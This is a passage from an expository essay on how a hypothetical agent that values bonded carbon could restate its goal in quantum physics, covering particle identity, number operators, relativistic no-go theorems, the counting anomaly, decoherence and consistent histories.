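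The carbon agent doesn't have to wait for an answer, because all these positions allow for a number of particles. For the agent attached to one atom, Goyal's analysis of identity over time is more useful. An observer can in principle watch two classical balls throughout a collision without disturbing them, and so know which is which afterwards. Quantum measurements disturb what they measure, so if two identical particles come close enough for their wave functions to overlap, nothing establishes which of the particles that come out is which of those that went in. (The exception is a mark that the collision leaves alone, such as a spin direction.)

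Inside a diamond, neighbouring nuclei are about 1.54 ångströms apart (an ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres) and vibrate by less than a tenth of an ångström, so their wave functions hardly overlap. An agent can follow "the atom at this site" for as long as the crystal lasts. If someone vaporises the diamond and grows a new one from the vapour, there may be no answer to where that atom went. An agent that values particular atoms can therefore keep its preference by restating it in terms of continuous paths, but it has to decide what it wants when atoms no longer have distinct paths.

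### From a number operator to a count of bonded carbon

For *n* particles of one kind, the number in a region Δ is the sum

$$N_\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_\Delta^{(i)}$$

where each term checks whether one label's position lies in the region. The possible values are 0, 1, 2 and so on. In non-relativistic quantum theory this count is exact, and it works even where the idea of separate particles does not. If *n* bosons are all in the same state, Dieks and Lubberdink prefer to speak of quanta of a field instead of particles, but the operator still gives *n*.

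A carbon nucleus is a group of protons and neutrons, so the agent has to define the group. It could count any six protons that lie within 10 femtometres of one another (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), provided that no seventh proton is within 1,000 femtometres. This rule is the first approximation, because Arbital's definition requires the strong force to bind the nucleus, and six protons that happened to fly past one another would satisfy the rule without being bound. The exact distances make little difference for ordinary matter, since a carbon nucleus is roughly five femtometres across and its nearest neighbour in a diamond is about 154,000 femtometres away.

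The agent then needs to know whether a nucleus has four carbon neighbours. Positions are jointly measurable, so the agent can define a function *c*(*x*) on complete arrangements *x* of the particles. It gives the number of carbon nuclei that have exactly four others within 2 ångströms. The corresponding operator *C* multiplies the wave function by *c*, and its expected value is

$$\langle C\rangle=\int c(x)\,|\psi(x)|^2\,dx$$

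Relabelling the particles does not change *c*, so *C* is a legitimate observable. In diamond, each nucleus has four neighbours at 1.54 ångströms and the next ones at 2.52. In graphite, each nucleus has three at 1.42 and the next ones at 2.46. A cutoff of 2 ångströms therefore gives the old answers for both, as would 1.9 or 2.1.

Distance is only a stand-in for a chemical bond. A bond depends on how the electrons are shared, which can't be determined from their positions at one instant, because the electrons in a good bond may at any moment be somewhere other than between the two nuclei. Under the distance rule, bare nuclei held at the right spacing would also get full credit, even with no electrons at all. A powerful maximiser would look for this sort of loophole. To close it, the agent could also require the electrons around each pair of nuclei to be close to their lowest-energy state for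 nuclei in those positions. "Around" and "close to" are further approximations, because neighbouring atoms share electrons and no sharp boundary divides one bond from the next.

The agent has to choose how to approximate when someone slowly pulls two atoms apart. The bond weakens continuously, and quantum theory doesn't specify a distance at which it ends. The agent's old model stored bonds as entries in a list, so it didn't need a limit on how far a bond could stretch. The agent now needs a rule for when a bond ends, but the rule matters only for atoms that are neither clearly bonded nor clearly separate.

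In an entangled state, the number of particles in a place can also be definite while the number of a particular sort there is indefinite. In an example from Dieks and Lubberdink, two electrons are far apart with opposite but indefinite spins. Exactly one electron is on the left, but the number of spin-up electrons there is indefinite. Similarly, after the press has run on a superposed electron, a box may contain a definite number of carbon nuclei but an indefinite number with four bonds. Whether to average over the possible counts is a separate question about values.

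### Why relativity rules out an exact local count

The construction so far treats position as an observable and the number of protons as fixed. Neither assumption holds exactly once special relativity comes in. Halvorson and Clifton, in *No place for particles in relativistic quantum theories?*, discuss a theorem that David Malament proved in 1996 about a single particle. Malament assumes that:

- nobody can detect the particle in two separate places at once;
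- shifting an experiment in space or time shifts its results to match;
- energy has a lowest possible value;
- a measurement in one region does not affect the statistics in another that no light signal could reach in time.

Malament derives from these assumptions that the probability of finding the particle in any bounded region is zero. *Localizable Particles in the Classical Limit of Quantum Field Theory* (2021) notes that he took this result as a reason to give up particle theories for field theories, where the basic quantities belong to places instead of particles.

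Non-relativistic field theory allows a local count, but Halvorson and Clifton prove that relativistic field theory does not. They keep Malament's assumptions, except the one about a single particle being in two places, and add that counts for separate regions sum, that the total number stays constant, and that no state of motion is absolute rest. These assumptions imply that $N_\Delta$ is zero for every bounded region in every state. An agent that insisted on an exact local count with these properties would therefore give every state a utility of zero and have no reason to do anything.

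A constant total number of particles is realistic only for fields that do not interact. Haag's theorem implies that interacting fields have no number operators, even for the whole of space. The philosopher Doreen Fraser has argued from such results that interacting fields have no particle interpretation. According to *Foundations of quantum physics III. Measurement* (2019), particles in these theories have meaning only in the limit long before and long after a collision, when they are far apart.

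The count can also depend on how the observer moves. *Emergence of particles from bosonic quantum field theory* points out that a state may look like a collection of particles in one reference frame but not in another. The best-known case is the Unruh effect, in which a detector with acceleration *a* responds to empty space as if it were in a warm bath of particles, with temperature

$$T=\frac{\hbar a}{2\pi c k}$$

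where *c* is the speed of light and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At the acceleration of a falling stone, this is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ degrees above absolute zero. The energy needed to make a carbon atom is more than 10³³ times the typical thermal energy at that temperature, so the agent will not find extra carbon by accelerating its detector.

For ordinary matter the other errors are tiny too. Halvorson and Clifton show that for any region and any margin of error, however small, there is a detector that never fires in empty space and differs from a strictly local measurement by less than that margin. The natural length scale for these effects is ħ/*mc*, where *m* is the particle's mass, and as a rough guide they shrink exponentially with distance measured in that unit. For a proton this length is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres. Neighbouring nuclei in a diamond are some 700,000 times that distance apart,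 which suggests an error of around e⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Chemical energies are also millions of times too small to create new protons. The agent's uncertainty about what counts as a bond is far larger than any error relativity adds.

Halvorson and Clifton conclude that talk of localised particles is, strictly speaking, a useful fiction. *Emergence of particles from bosonic quantum field theory* takes the milder view that particles exist but are not fundamental. This view suits the carbon agent better because the agent's goal was never about fundamental things. A carbon atom was already an arrangement of protons, neutrons and electrons, and an arrangement can be real enough to be counted even if its boundaries are slightly blurred.

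### Lewis's counting anomaly

Small blurs can still add up when a preference concerns a very large number of atoms at once. In 1997 the philosopher Peter Lewis raised such a problem for theories in which wave functions really collapse. Collapse in these theories leaves a little of an object's amplitude far away, and even without collapse, a wave function evolving under the Schrödinger equation almost never stays entirely inside a bounded region.

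Lewis used marbles in a box, but atoms do as well. Suppose that each of *n* atoms has a weight of 1 − ε for being in the box, that is, a squared amplitude of 1 − ε, and that the atoms are independent of one another. The expected number in the box is *n*(1 − ε). The weight of the statement that all *n* are in the box is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

Let ε be 10⁻¹⁰ and *n* be 10¹², enough carbon for a speck of diamond about two micrometres wide. The expected number of atoms in the box is 10¹² − 100, so on average only one in ten billion is missing. But the weight of "all the atoms are in the box" is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

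This becomes a paradox when we translate weights into statements about where things are. David Albert and Barry Loewer proposed that a particle is in a region if at least 1 − *p* of its squared amplitude is there, for some small *p*. Clifton and Monton (1999), in *Losing Your Marbles in Wavefunction Collapse Theories*, call the extension of this rule to many particles the fuzzy link. If *p* is one in a million, the rule implies that each atom is in the box, but also that they are not all in the box. Lewis concluded that under collapse theories, arithmetic does not strictly apply to ordinary objects.

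GianCarlo Ghirardi and Angelo Bassi replied that collapses would destroy such a state within about a millionth of a second. They also calculated that for one-gram marbles, ε is so small that the universe contains too little matter to make enough marbles for the mismatch to arise. Clifton and Monton answered that a collapse of one marble does not affect the others, so the marbles stay independent and the mismatch reappears in a new form. They added that the size of the universe is a contingent fact and that one can run the argument with microscopic particles, whose ε need not be small.

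Another reply is to use a stricter threshold for single atoms than for collections. To guarantee that "all" is true whenever each atom is in the box, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be more than one half. With 10¹² atoms, *p* would have to be below 7 × 10⁻¹³. But each atom has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ outside, so none of them would count as in the box any longer.

One could also apply the threshold only to single particles and let facts about collections follow. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2007) presents this as an obvious remedy that seems to fit the meaning of ordinary language. But "all the atoms are in the box" would then be true even though a check would almost certainly find some missing. Clifton and Monton object that anyone willing to accept this has little reason to want collapses.

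Their own defence is that nobody could observe the failure. Suppose each atom has a device that records whether the atom is in the box, and another device records the total number in the box. The interaction entangles the atoms with all the devices, and in every term of the resulting state the total matches the individual records. A collapse then selects one of these terms, at least approximately. In the example, the total will probably read within a few dozen of 10¹² − 100, and the matching number of individual devices will read "out".

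In *More about Dynamical Reduction*, Bassi and Ghirardi respond that their theory should be read as describing where mass is, rather than through the fuzzy link. Clifton and Monton, in *Counting Marbles With 'Accessible' Mass Density*, reply that a similar puzzle returns. Each atom has a fraction 1 − ε of its mass in the box, so the total mass in the box is short by the mass of 100 atoms, and one could equally say that 100 atoms are missing. *Paradoxes and Primitive Ontology in Collapse Theories of Quantum Mechanics* (2011) defends the mass reading, on which every marble is in the box at the start.

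Frigg (2002), in *On the Property Structure of Realist Collapse of Quantum Mechanics*, concludes more generally that a plausible principle for combining the properties of parts into those of a whole fails in all realist collapse interpretations. Lewis himself, in *Four strategies for dealing with the counting anomaly in spontaneous collapse theories*, rejects the other replies and suggests an analogy with paradoxes about knowledge. Clifton and Monton mention the best known of these, in which each lottery ticket is almost certain to lose although one must win.

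The carbon agent can avoid the problem the way a gambler avoids the lottery paradox, by keeping track of probabilities instead of rounding each one up to certainty. Clifton and Monton note that a collapse theorist cannot do this without giving up the fuzzy link, which puts objects in definite places. But the agent only needs a utility, so it can use the weights directly to compute an expected count.

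Rounding would also give the agent bad incentives. If *p* were 0.4, an atom with a weight of 0.6 for being bonded would count as fully bonded. The agent would then have no incentive to increase that weight, although a check would find only about 60 percent of such atoms in diamond.

### Which preferences about numbers are stable

The expected count is a sum with one term per atom, and each term depends only on that atom's own weight, so it does not matter whether the atoms are independent. Suppose we replace the 10¹² independent atoms with a superposition of all of them in the box, with weight 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, and all of them outside. The expected count is still 10¹² − 100, but the weight of "all in the box" rises from 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to almost 1. Preferences about whether every atom is in the box therefore depend on correlations that do not affect the expected count.

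The table applies several preferences to the independent atoms.

| What the agent wants | What the state offers |
|---|---|
| As many atoms as possible in the box | 10¹² − 100 on average, typically within about 10 |
| At least 10¹² − 1,000 atoms in the box | A weight that is 1 for every practical purpose |
| Every atom in the box | A weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| An even number of atoms in the box | A weight of 1/2, to more than 80 decimal places |
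| One labelled atom in the box | No corresponding observable |

The carbon agent's old utility is the kind in the first row, with "bonded to four others" in place of "in the box". Small changes to ε or to the cutoff for a bond change it by a correspondingly small fraction. A utility that depends on whether the count reaches a minimum is nearly as insensitive to these changes, provided the minimum is not within a few dozen atoms of the expected count.

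An agent that wants a flawless diamond, with every atom in place, is in a worse position. It can still rank its options, since reducing ε from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹² would raise the weight of success from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 0.37. But under its old physics it could finish a crystal and stop, whereas now it would keep using resources to reduce the remaining amplitude outside the lattice, and it would do better with smaller crystals. It could return to something like its old behaviour by accepting one misplaced atom in a million, but the original goal doesn't specify how many misplaced atoms are acceptable.

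## How decoherence produces definite objects, and how much choice it leaves

Every quantum state has an expected count of bonded carbon, but most have no definite one. The carbon agent's old utility applied to definite arrangements of atoms. Decoherence explains why everything the agent has handled so far seemed to be in such an arrangement. Interaction with air and light splits the quantum state into branches, which hardly affect one another and each behave like a classical world. Physics does not fix the exact boundaries between branches, so the agent needs to know whether its count depends on where it places them.

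### A speck of diamond in two places

Take a diamond sphere 0.8 micrometres across, which contains about 5 × 10¹⁰ carbon atoms. Physicists hope to put diamonds of this size into a superposition of two places, as part of a test of whether gravity obeys quantum theory. Suppose that one is in the state

$$0.6\,|L\rangle+0.8\,|R\rangle$$

where *L* and *R* are places 10 micrometres apart. An air molecule in state $|E_0\rangle$ then flies past. It leaves in state $|E_L\rangle$ if the diamond is on the left and in state $|E_R\rangle$ if the diamond is on the right. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, the superposition becomes

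$$0.6\,|L\rangle|E_L\rangle+0.8\,|R\rangle|E_R\rangle$$

The diamond now has no state vector of its own. Physicists predict measurements on the diamond alone with a reduced density matrix, which averages over everything a measurement of the environment could find. With the general formula in *Quantum Decoherence* (2019), a review of the subject, the matrix for this state is

$$\rho=\begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\,c\\ 0.48\,c^* & 0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=\langle E_R|E_L\rangle$$

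The diagonal entries are the Born-rule probabilities of finding the diamond on the left and on the right. The number *c* is the overlap of the two environment states. It is 1 if they are the same state and 0 if some measurement could tell them apart with certainty.

Interference depends on the off-diagonal entries. If *c* is real, a test of whether the diamond is in the state $(|L\rangle+|R\rangle)/\sqrt2$ succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.48*c*. Before the collision, *c* is 1 and the probability is 0.98, as it was for the electron with the same amplitudes. Once *c* reaches 0, the probability is 0.5, the same as for a batch of diamonds each definitely on one side or the other.

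This happens even if nobody looks at the air molecule. No single particle has to distinguish the two places well, because the overlaps multiply. If each passing photon reduced *c* by 1 percent, a thousand photons would reduce it to about 0.00004.

Some states also survive this process better than others. A collision leaves a diamond on the left where it is, but it entangles a diamond in the state $(|L\rangle+|R\rangle)/\sqrt2$ with the particle that hit it. Collisions depend on where things are, so the states that survive them have nearly definite positions. In detailed models of a heavy particle in a gas, these states are narrow wave packets that follow the classical equations of motion. The agent therefore has a physical reason to treat position as special.

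Both terms are still in the total state, so a measurement on the diamond and the air together could in principle reveal the interference again. Decoherence follows from ordinary quantum theory under any interpretation, and it does not select one outcome. When *c* is 0, the matrix has the same entries as one used to describe an agent's ignorance of where the diamond is, but an agent that knows the total state isn't missing any information.

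### How fast interference disappears

In many models the overlap decays exponentially, in proportion to $e^{-t/\tau}$. If the wavelength of the arriving particles is much longer than the separation Δ*x*, the decoherence time is

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\Lambda(\Delta x)^2}$$

where Λ depends on how many particles arrive and how the object scatters them. Doubling the separation makes interference disappear four times as fast. If the wavelength is much shorter than the separation, a single collision is enough, and τ is just the average time between collisions. Schut, Andriolo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoherence rate expression due to air molecule scattering in spatial qubits*, give the rate for a sphere of radius *R* in a gas:

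$$\frac1\tau=2nR^2\sqrt{\frac{2\pi kT}{m}}$$

Here *n* is the number of molecules per unit volume, *m* is the mass of each and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature the wavelength of an air molecule is about 0.02 nanometres, which is shorter than a carbon-carbon bond, so this formula applies to almost any separation of interest. In ordinary air about 6 × 10¹⁵ molecules hit the diamond sphere every second.

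*Quantum Decoherence* includes a table of classic estimates of how quickly interference disappears for a dust grain and a large molecule, each in a superposition of two places as far apart as the object is wide. For air at normal pressure, the table gives 10⁻³¹ seconds for the grain and 10⁻¹⁹ seconds for the molecule. Both figures are far too short, because interference cannot disappear faster than air molecules arrive. They come from the long-wavelength formula, which doesn't apply here. The table's figure of 10⁻¹⁸ seconds for a grain in room-temperature heat radiation is also too short, because photons don't arrive that quickly.

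The table below uses the collision formula for the two gases. The grain's time in heat radiation comes from a scattering rate that Erich Joos and Dieter Zeh calculated in 1985; *Conceptual issues in quantum cosmology* reproduces the rate. The vacuum has a million molecules per cubic centimetre, as in *Apparent wave function collapse caused by scattering*.

| Environment | Dust grain, 10 micrometres | Large molecule, 10 nanometres |
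|---|---|---|
| Cosmic background radiation | 1 second | 10²⁴ seconds |
| Heat radiation at room temperature | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁶ seconds (12 days) |
| Laboratory vacuum | 3 × 10⁻⁵ seconds | 30 seconds |
| Air at normal pressure | 10⁻¹⁸ seconds | 10⁻¹² seconds |

A molecular collision takes longer than 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, so the smallest figure is better read as a collision rate than as a measurable time. The theory works well where experimenters have been able to test it. For example, fullerenes (cages of carbon atoms) lose their interference at the predicted rate when they collide with background gas.

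Keeping a large object coherent takes an extreme vacuum. Schut and colleagues calculate that the diamond sphere would stay coherent for about 20 seconds in a gas at 1 degree above absolute zero only if the pressure were about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ pascals. That is about 2 × 10¹⁸ times lower than atmospheric pressure.

The carbon agent cares less about where a lump is than about how its atoms are arranged. Decoherence affects this arrangement too. *Conceptual issues in quantum cosmology* gives the spatial structure of molecules as another important example of something decoherence makes classical. In the press, light is enough to cause decoherence. Diamond lets most visible light through and graphite absorbs it, so light that reaches the gram ends up in a different state in each case. The electron already carries a record of which happened, but an experimenter might bring the electron and the gram back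 together to test for interference. Once light and air also carry records, that test would have to include every photon and molecule involved. For practical purposes, the state then has two independent parts, one with a count of *N* (the number of atoms in a gram of diamond) and one with a count of 0.

### The largest objects yet shown to interfere

The heaviest particles to show interference so far are clusters of sodium atoms. Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, observed it in clusters of 5,000 to 10,000 atoms, about 8 nanometres wide, with an average mass of 172,000 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). The previous record, from 2019, used molecules of just over 25,000 daltons, according to the University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity*.

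The clusters fly at about 160 metres per second through three standing waves of ultraviolet light, each about a metre from the next. Each wave has alternating bright and dark stripes that repeat every 133 nanometres. The bright stripes in the first wave ionise clusters, which the apparatus then removes, so only clusters near the dark stripes continue. Confining a cluster to a narrow stripe makes its sideways momentum uncertain, so its wave function spreads out before it reaches the second wave, which shifts the wave function's phase by an amount that depends on position. The different parts of the wave function then interfere and form a striped pattern at the third wave. The team measured this pattern by moving the third wave sideways. Scientific American's *Largest-ever 'superposition' supersizes Schrödinger's cat* describes each cluster as being in a superposition of places 133 nanometres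 apart.

Classical particles passing through three gratings also produce stripes, so the team tested whether the clusters were in superpositions by varying the power of the second light wave. The contrast of the stripes, at most about 10 percent, changed as quantum theory predicts and differed clearly from the classical prediction. Heavier clusters, of 400,000 to a million daltons, gave stripes with a contrast of 66 percent. But quantum and classical theory make the same prediction for such masses at the speed used, so these runs aren't evidence of superposition. Pedalino and colleagues expect that slowing the clusters to about 25 metres per second would make the two predictions differ.

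The experiment also needed a good vacuum, because in ordinary air a gas molecule would hit a cluster of this size every two trillionths of a second. In the vacuum, by the collision formula, fewer than one cluster in ten would meet a gas molecule during the flight of about 12 milliseconds.

While a cluster is in flight, the number of atoms in a small box around one of its possible positions is not definite, and measuring it would give either about 7,000 or zero. But the cluster's total number of atoms is definite, and so is the number of neighbours each atom has, because the distances between the atoms are the same wherever the cluster is. If the clusters were made of diamond, the carbon agent could assign each one a definite utility throughout the flight, but an agent that wanted diamond in a particular vault could not.

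A gram of diamond has about 7 × 10¹⁸ times as many atoms as one of these clusters, so real collapses could still occur at some scale in between. But the experiment excludes many theories of this kind. According to the University of Vienna's page, an electron would have to stay in a superposition for 80 million years to exclude as much. Heavier objects will be harder to test. *Localized Decoherence as a Constructive Tool* (2026) explains that they need light of shorter wavelength, and that eventually a single scattering event can destroy the superposition. *Proposal for matter-wave interferometry with a rare-earth-doped microparticle* (2026) describes a possible way to reach much higher masses.

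### Histories that have probabilities

The agent plans ahead, so it needs branches that persist over time. The decoherent histories approach defines these branches for a closed system, which can be the whole universe. Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle developed it by combining decoherence with an earlier formalism called consistent histories. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi, 2018) gives the definitions.

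At each of several times, one chooses a set of statements about the system of which exactly one can be true, such as "the diamond is in this cell". Each statement has a projection *P*, an operator that keeps the part of the state in which the statement is true and removes the rest. A history α takes one statement from each time. Its branch vector is

$$\psi_\alpha=P_{\alpha_n}(t_n)\cdots P_{\alpha_1}(t_1)\,\psi_0$$

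where the times in brackets indicate that the state evolves normally between projections. The weight of the history is the squared length of this vector, $p_\alpha=\|\psi_\alpha\|^2$. The weights behave as probabilities if different histories do not interfere:

$$\langle\psi_\alpha|\psi_\beta\rangle=0\quad\text{whenever }\alpha\neq\beta$$

A set of histories that meets this condition is consistent.

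The particle and two beam splitters show why the condition is necessary. The particle enters on the upper path and always comes out on the upper path. Consider the four histories that specify its path between the splitters and its path afterwards:

| Path between the splitters | Path afterwards | Branch vector | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Upper | ½ \|0⟩ | ¼ |
| Lower | Upper | ½ \|0⟩ | ¼ |
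| Upper | Lower | ½ \|1⟩ | ¼ |
| Lower | Lower | −½ \|1⟩ | ¼ |

The weights of the two histories that end on the lower path add up to ½, but the particle never comes out there, because their branch vectors, ½|1⟩ and −½|1⟩, cancel. These histories are not consistent, so their weights are not probabilities. With a detector between the splitters, each branch vector would also include the detector's state, so all four would be orthogonal and each history would have a probability of ¼. Air and light have the same effect on a lump of diamond, although the overlaps between branch vectors never become exactly zero.

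Consistent histories are closely related to branching trees. Mandolesi states a theorem that any set of histories that never merge after separating is consistent. Conversely, one can refine any consistent set into a set that branches this way.

However, a consistent history may look nothing like ordinary experience. Gell-Mann and Hartle therefore also wanted histories to be quasi-classical, so that each history approximately follows classical equations of motion except when a quantum event, such as a spin measurement, interrupts it. To get such histories, one divides the values of ordinary quantities like position into cells. The cells must be large enough for decoherence to work between them and small enough for the precision one needs.

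### Branches as patterns in the state

Branches do not appear in the basic equations of quantum theory. David Wallace, a philosopher who defends the Everett interpretation, argues in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012) that they are real anyway, in the way that tigers are. A tiger is a pattern in the behaviour of molecules. Tigers do not appear in the laws of particle physics either, but zoologists can use the concept of a tiger to explain and predict things that would be hopeless to work out molecule by molecule. Wallace adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion that this usefulness makes a pattern real. After the press has run, the diamond part of the state evolves as a gram of diamond would, and the graphite part makes no noticeable difference to it. Chemistry therefore works in each part, and each part counts as containing real carbon.

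Patterns have vague edges. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005), an unpublished paper that Wallace may no longer endorse, describes the branching structure as emerging somewhat imprecisely from the underlying physics. It also reports that most people, though not all, think decoherence has solved the problem of which states define the branches. The agent already counts atoms whose boundaries are slightly blurred, so it can accept patterns without changing what it values.

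Critics object that the account assumes part of what it should explain, because it treats a tiny overlap between branches as no overlap. This is reasonable if small amplitudes mean small probabilities, but that is the Born rule, which Wallace wants to derive from how agents should choose once there are branches. Mandolesi attributes this charge of circularity to a 2007 paper by David Baker. Wallace answers that decoherence can produce branches without any assumption about probabilities, because the length of a vector measures how close two states are, whatever else it means, and the Schrödinger equation keeps close states close. Mandolesi replies that until one has the Born rule, one can't be sure that the branches are well behaved.

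The objection has some force. Suppose a state consists almost entirely of an intact diamond but has a component, with a squared amplitude of 10⁻²⁰, in which the diamond has burned. The small component can be as detailed as the large one, so it isn't shown to be unimportant just because the total state is close to "intact diamond". The carbon agent can disregard the small component if it accepts that very similar states should have very similar utilities, which was one of the tests for a translation. But this is a condition on the agent's values and does not follow from physics.

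### The number of branches and the number of atoms

Suppose that the diamond sphere has drifted and could be anywhere along a line one millimetre long. If the agent divides the line into cells one micrometre wide, it gets a thousand branches. With cells ten nanometres wide it gets a hundred thousand. If the cells become too small, the histories start to interfere, but this happens gradually, and no exact width marks the limit. Branching also goes on constantly, since almost any interaction can cause it. Wallace concludes, as Mandolesi reports, that there is no good way to count branches. (His argument that a rational agent should be indifferent to branching as such relies partly on this.)

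Whatever the width of the cells, every branch contains 5 × 10¹⁰ carbon atoms bonded to four others, ignoring the surface. But an agent that added up the atoms in all the branches would get 5 × 10¹³ with the wide cells and 5 × 10¹⁵ with the narrow ones, so its total would depend on the arbitrary choice of cell width even though the diamond was the same. If the agent instead multiplies each count by the weight of its branch before adding, the total is 5 × 10¹⁰ either way, because the weights of the narrow cells add up to the weight of the wide cell that contains them.

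More generally, let *C* be the operator for the count of bonded carbon, and divide the state ψ at one moment into branches $\psi_\alpha=P_\alpha\psi$. If every projection commutes with *C*, meaning that the order in which one applies the two makes no difference, then

$$\sum_\alpha\langle\psi_\alpha|C|\psi_\alpha\rangle=\langle\psi|C|\psi\rangle$$

so the weighted total is the same for all such divisions. A branch also has a definite count of its own if its projection admits only arrangements with the same number of bonded atoms.

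Cells for the position of a whole lump of diamond meet both conditions at almost any width. Cells a tenth of an ångström wide for the position of each nucleus also meet them, because they fix the distances between nuclei well enough to tell bonded neighbours from the next nearest nuclei.

A division is too coarse if it specifies only that a gram of carbon is on the bench. The press then leads to one branch, in which the gram has no definite count, so the old utility function doesn't apply inside the branch, even though the weighted total is still 0.36*N*. A division is too fine if it specifies the position of every nucleus to within about a third of a picometre (10⁻¹² metres). Confining a carbon nucleus that tightly gives it an average kinetic energy of around 3.6 electronvolts, which is about the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Each branch would contain an exact count for an instant, and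 then the crystal would explode.

The agent therefore has a wide range of grains to choose from, and its choice within that range makes no difference to the count.

### Consistent histories with no carbon to count

Much more radical choices are possible. In 1996 the physicists Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent showed that a quantum system generally has a vast number of consistent sets of histories, most of them nothing like the classical world. Two such sets can be incompatible, which means that the formalism permits either description of a process but no single consistent set contains both.

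After the press has run, the usual division has a diamond branch and a graphite branch. One could instead divide the state by asking whether the carbon is in one or the other of the states

$$|\pm\rangle=\frac{|\text{diamond}\rangle\pm|\text{graphite}\rangle}{\sqrt2}$$

At a single time, any complete set of mutually exclusive statements is consistent, so this division is allowed. The branch vectors are

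$$\frac{0.6\,|\text{up}\rangle\pm0.8\,|\text{down}\rangle}{\sqrt2}\,|\pm\rangle$$

and each has a weight of ½. Neither branch has a definite carbon count, and the expected count in each is *N*/2. The weighted total is therefore 0.5*N* instead of 0.36*N*, because these projections do not commute with *C*. This could change the agent's decision. Offered 0.4*N* for certain, it would turn down the press under the usual division and run it under this one.

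Another consistent set of histories uses exact values of the total energy of the universe. These histories never interfere, because energy is conserved. But nothing happens in them, so the expected count of carbon in each history is the same before and after the press runs, and an agent that used this set would have no reason to run it.

Dowker and Kent also showed that a set of histories that has been quasi-classical until now has many consistent continuations that are not quasi-classical. Consistency alone therefore does not guarantee that there will still be carbon for the agent to count in the future.

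One reply is to require histories to be quasi-classical as well as consistent. Everettians can add that the other sets do them no harm, because they are only different ways of dividing up a single state, and the state still contains the quasi-classical patterns. The carbon agent has a reason of its own to add the requirement. Its old utility depends on where nuclei are, so a division without approximate positions cannot be a translation of that utility. (The choice of a set is harder for an agent whose values are about computations.)

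Another way to exclude the unwanted sets is to find a physical feature they lack. In *Objective past of a quantum universe*, Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2016) proposed that the events of an objective past are those that leave records in many separate parts of the environment, so that many observers can discover them independently. After the press has run, any small sample of the light that has reached the gram can show whether it is diamond or graphite, but no such sample can show whether the carbon is in $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$. Requiring redundant records therefore excludes the strange division in this example, but only if one already knows how to divide the environment into separate parts.

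Computer simulations suggest that consistency may be easy to achieve for the right quantities. Strasberg, Reinhard and Schindler (2024), in *First Principles Numerical Demonstration of Emergent Decoherent Histories*, solved the Schrödinger equation exactly for a model with random interactions and no separate environment, and examined histories covering up to five points in time. They found that histories of slow, coarse quantities interfered less in larger systems, and they conjecture that interference falls exponentially with the number of particles. The model is very different from a gram of carbon, and someone still has to choose which quantities to follow. But the amount of diamond in a lump is a coarse quantity, and a slow one, since it can stay the same for millions of years.

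### Do the state and the Hamiltonian determine positions?

All these replies assume that quantum theory specifies which operators represent positions or separate systems. Some Everettians hope to do without this assumption. Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh propose that a state vector and a Hamiltonian (the operator for total energy, which also determines how the state changes) completely describe the world, and that space and everything in it emerge from them. Stoica (2021) argues in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* that this is impossible.

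Suppose that a press will turn a gram of graphite into diamond tonight. An operator *U* that commutes with the Hamiltonian turns today's state vector into tomorrow's, so both vectors have exactly the same relations to the Hamiltonian. If a rule for finding positions uses only these relations and gives a unique answer, the world must look the same on both days relative to those positions, and the rule cannot distinguish the graphite from the diamond. A rule that can distinguish them must have more than one answer, and Stoica proves that it then has infinitely many.

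For the carbon agent this means that *C* has rivals, for example

$$\tilde C=U^{-1}CU$$

The operator *C̃* has the same possible values as *C* and the same relations to the Hamiltonian. Its expected value today is the value *C* will have tomorrow. If the agent uses *C̃* as its carbon count, then by that count the gram is already diamond. Other operators that commute with the Hamiltonian give counts that match neither the past nor the future of the agent's own world.

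Carroll and Singh rely on a result by Cotler, Penington and Ranard that a Hamiltonian almost always allows at most one division into subsystems with local interactions. Stoica answers that such a division still isn't enough to describe the world, and adds in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024) that the theory needs further observables with a stated physical meaning. Others are still looking for a suitable rule. For instance, *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) tries to recover the preferred observables by choosing the subsystems that interact least.

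In 2025 Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio presented a unique division into subsystems as a counterexample to Stoica's theorem. They specify in advance how entangled the subsystems are. Stoica replied in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026) that fixed values would conflict with the observed fact that entanglement changes over time. The values must then either change on a prescribed schedule or apply only at one special moment, and he argues that both options amount to putting the division in by hand.

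Stoica does not dispute decoherence, but he concludes that a quantum theory must specify what some of its operators mean, as textbook theories do when they identify which ones represent position. The carbon agent learned quantum theory from experiments that supplied this meaning, because their rulers and detectors respond to position in the ordinary sense. It should keep that meaning even if it later adopts a theory with only a state vector and a Hamiltonian. Otherwise it could adopt *C̃* today, conclude that the graphite in front of it is already diamond, and cancel tonight's run of the press.

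## Whether the old words already refer to things inside a branch

Perhaps very little needs translating. On this view, "carbon atom" always meant whatever does what carbon does, such as having a nuclear charge of six, forming up to four bonds and burning to carbon dioxide, rather than a small labelled ball. Inside a branch, a pattern in the quantum state does all of this, so the carbon agent can keep its utility function and go on counting carbon atoms.

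Scientists often define things by their role. After physicists discovered that temperature is a matter of how particles move, people still counted rooms as warm. Saunders (2016), in *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, treats chance the same way. Experimenters measure chances by collecting statistics, people match their degrees of belief to the chances, and chance events are uncertain before they happen. Saunders argues that branch weights fit this description, so "chance" has always referred to them.

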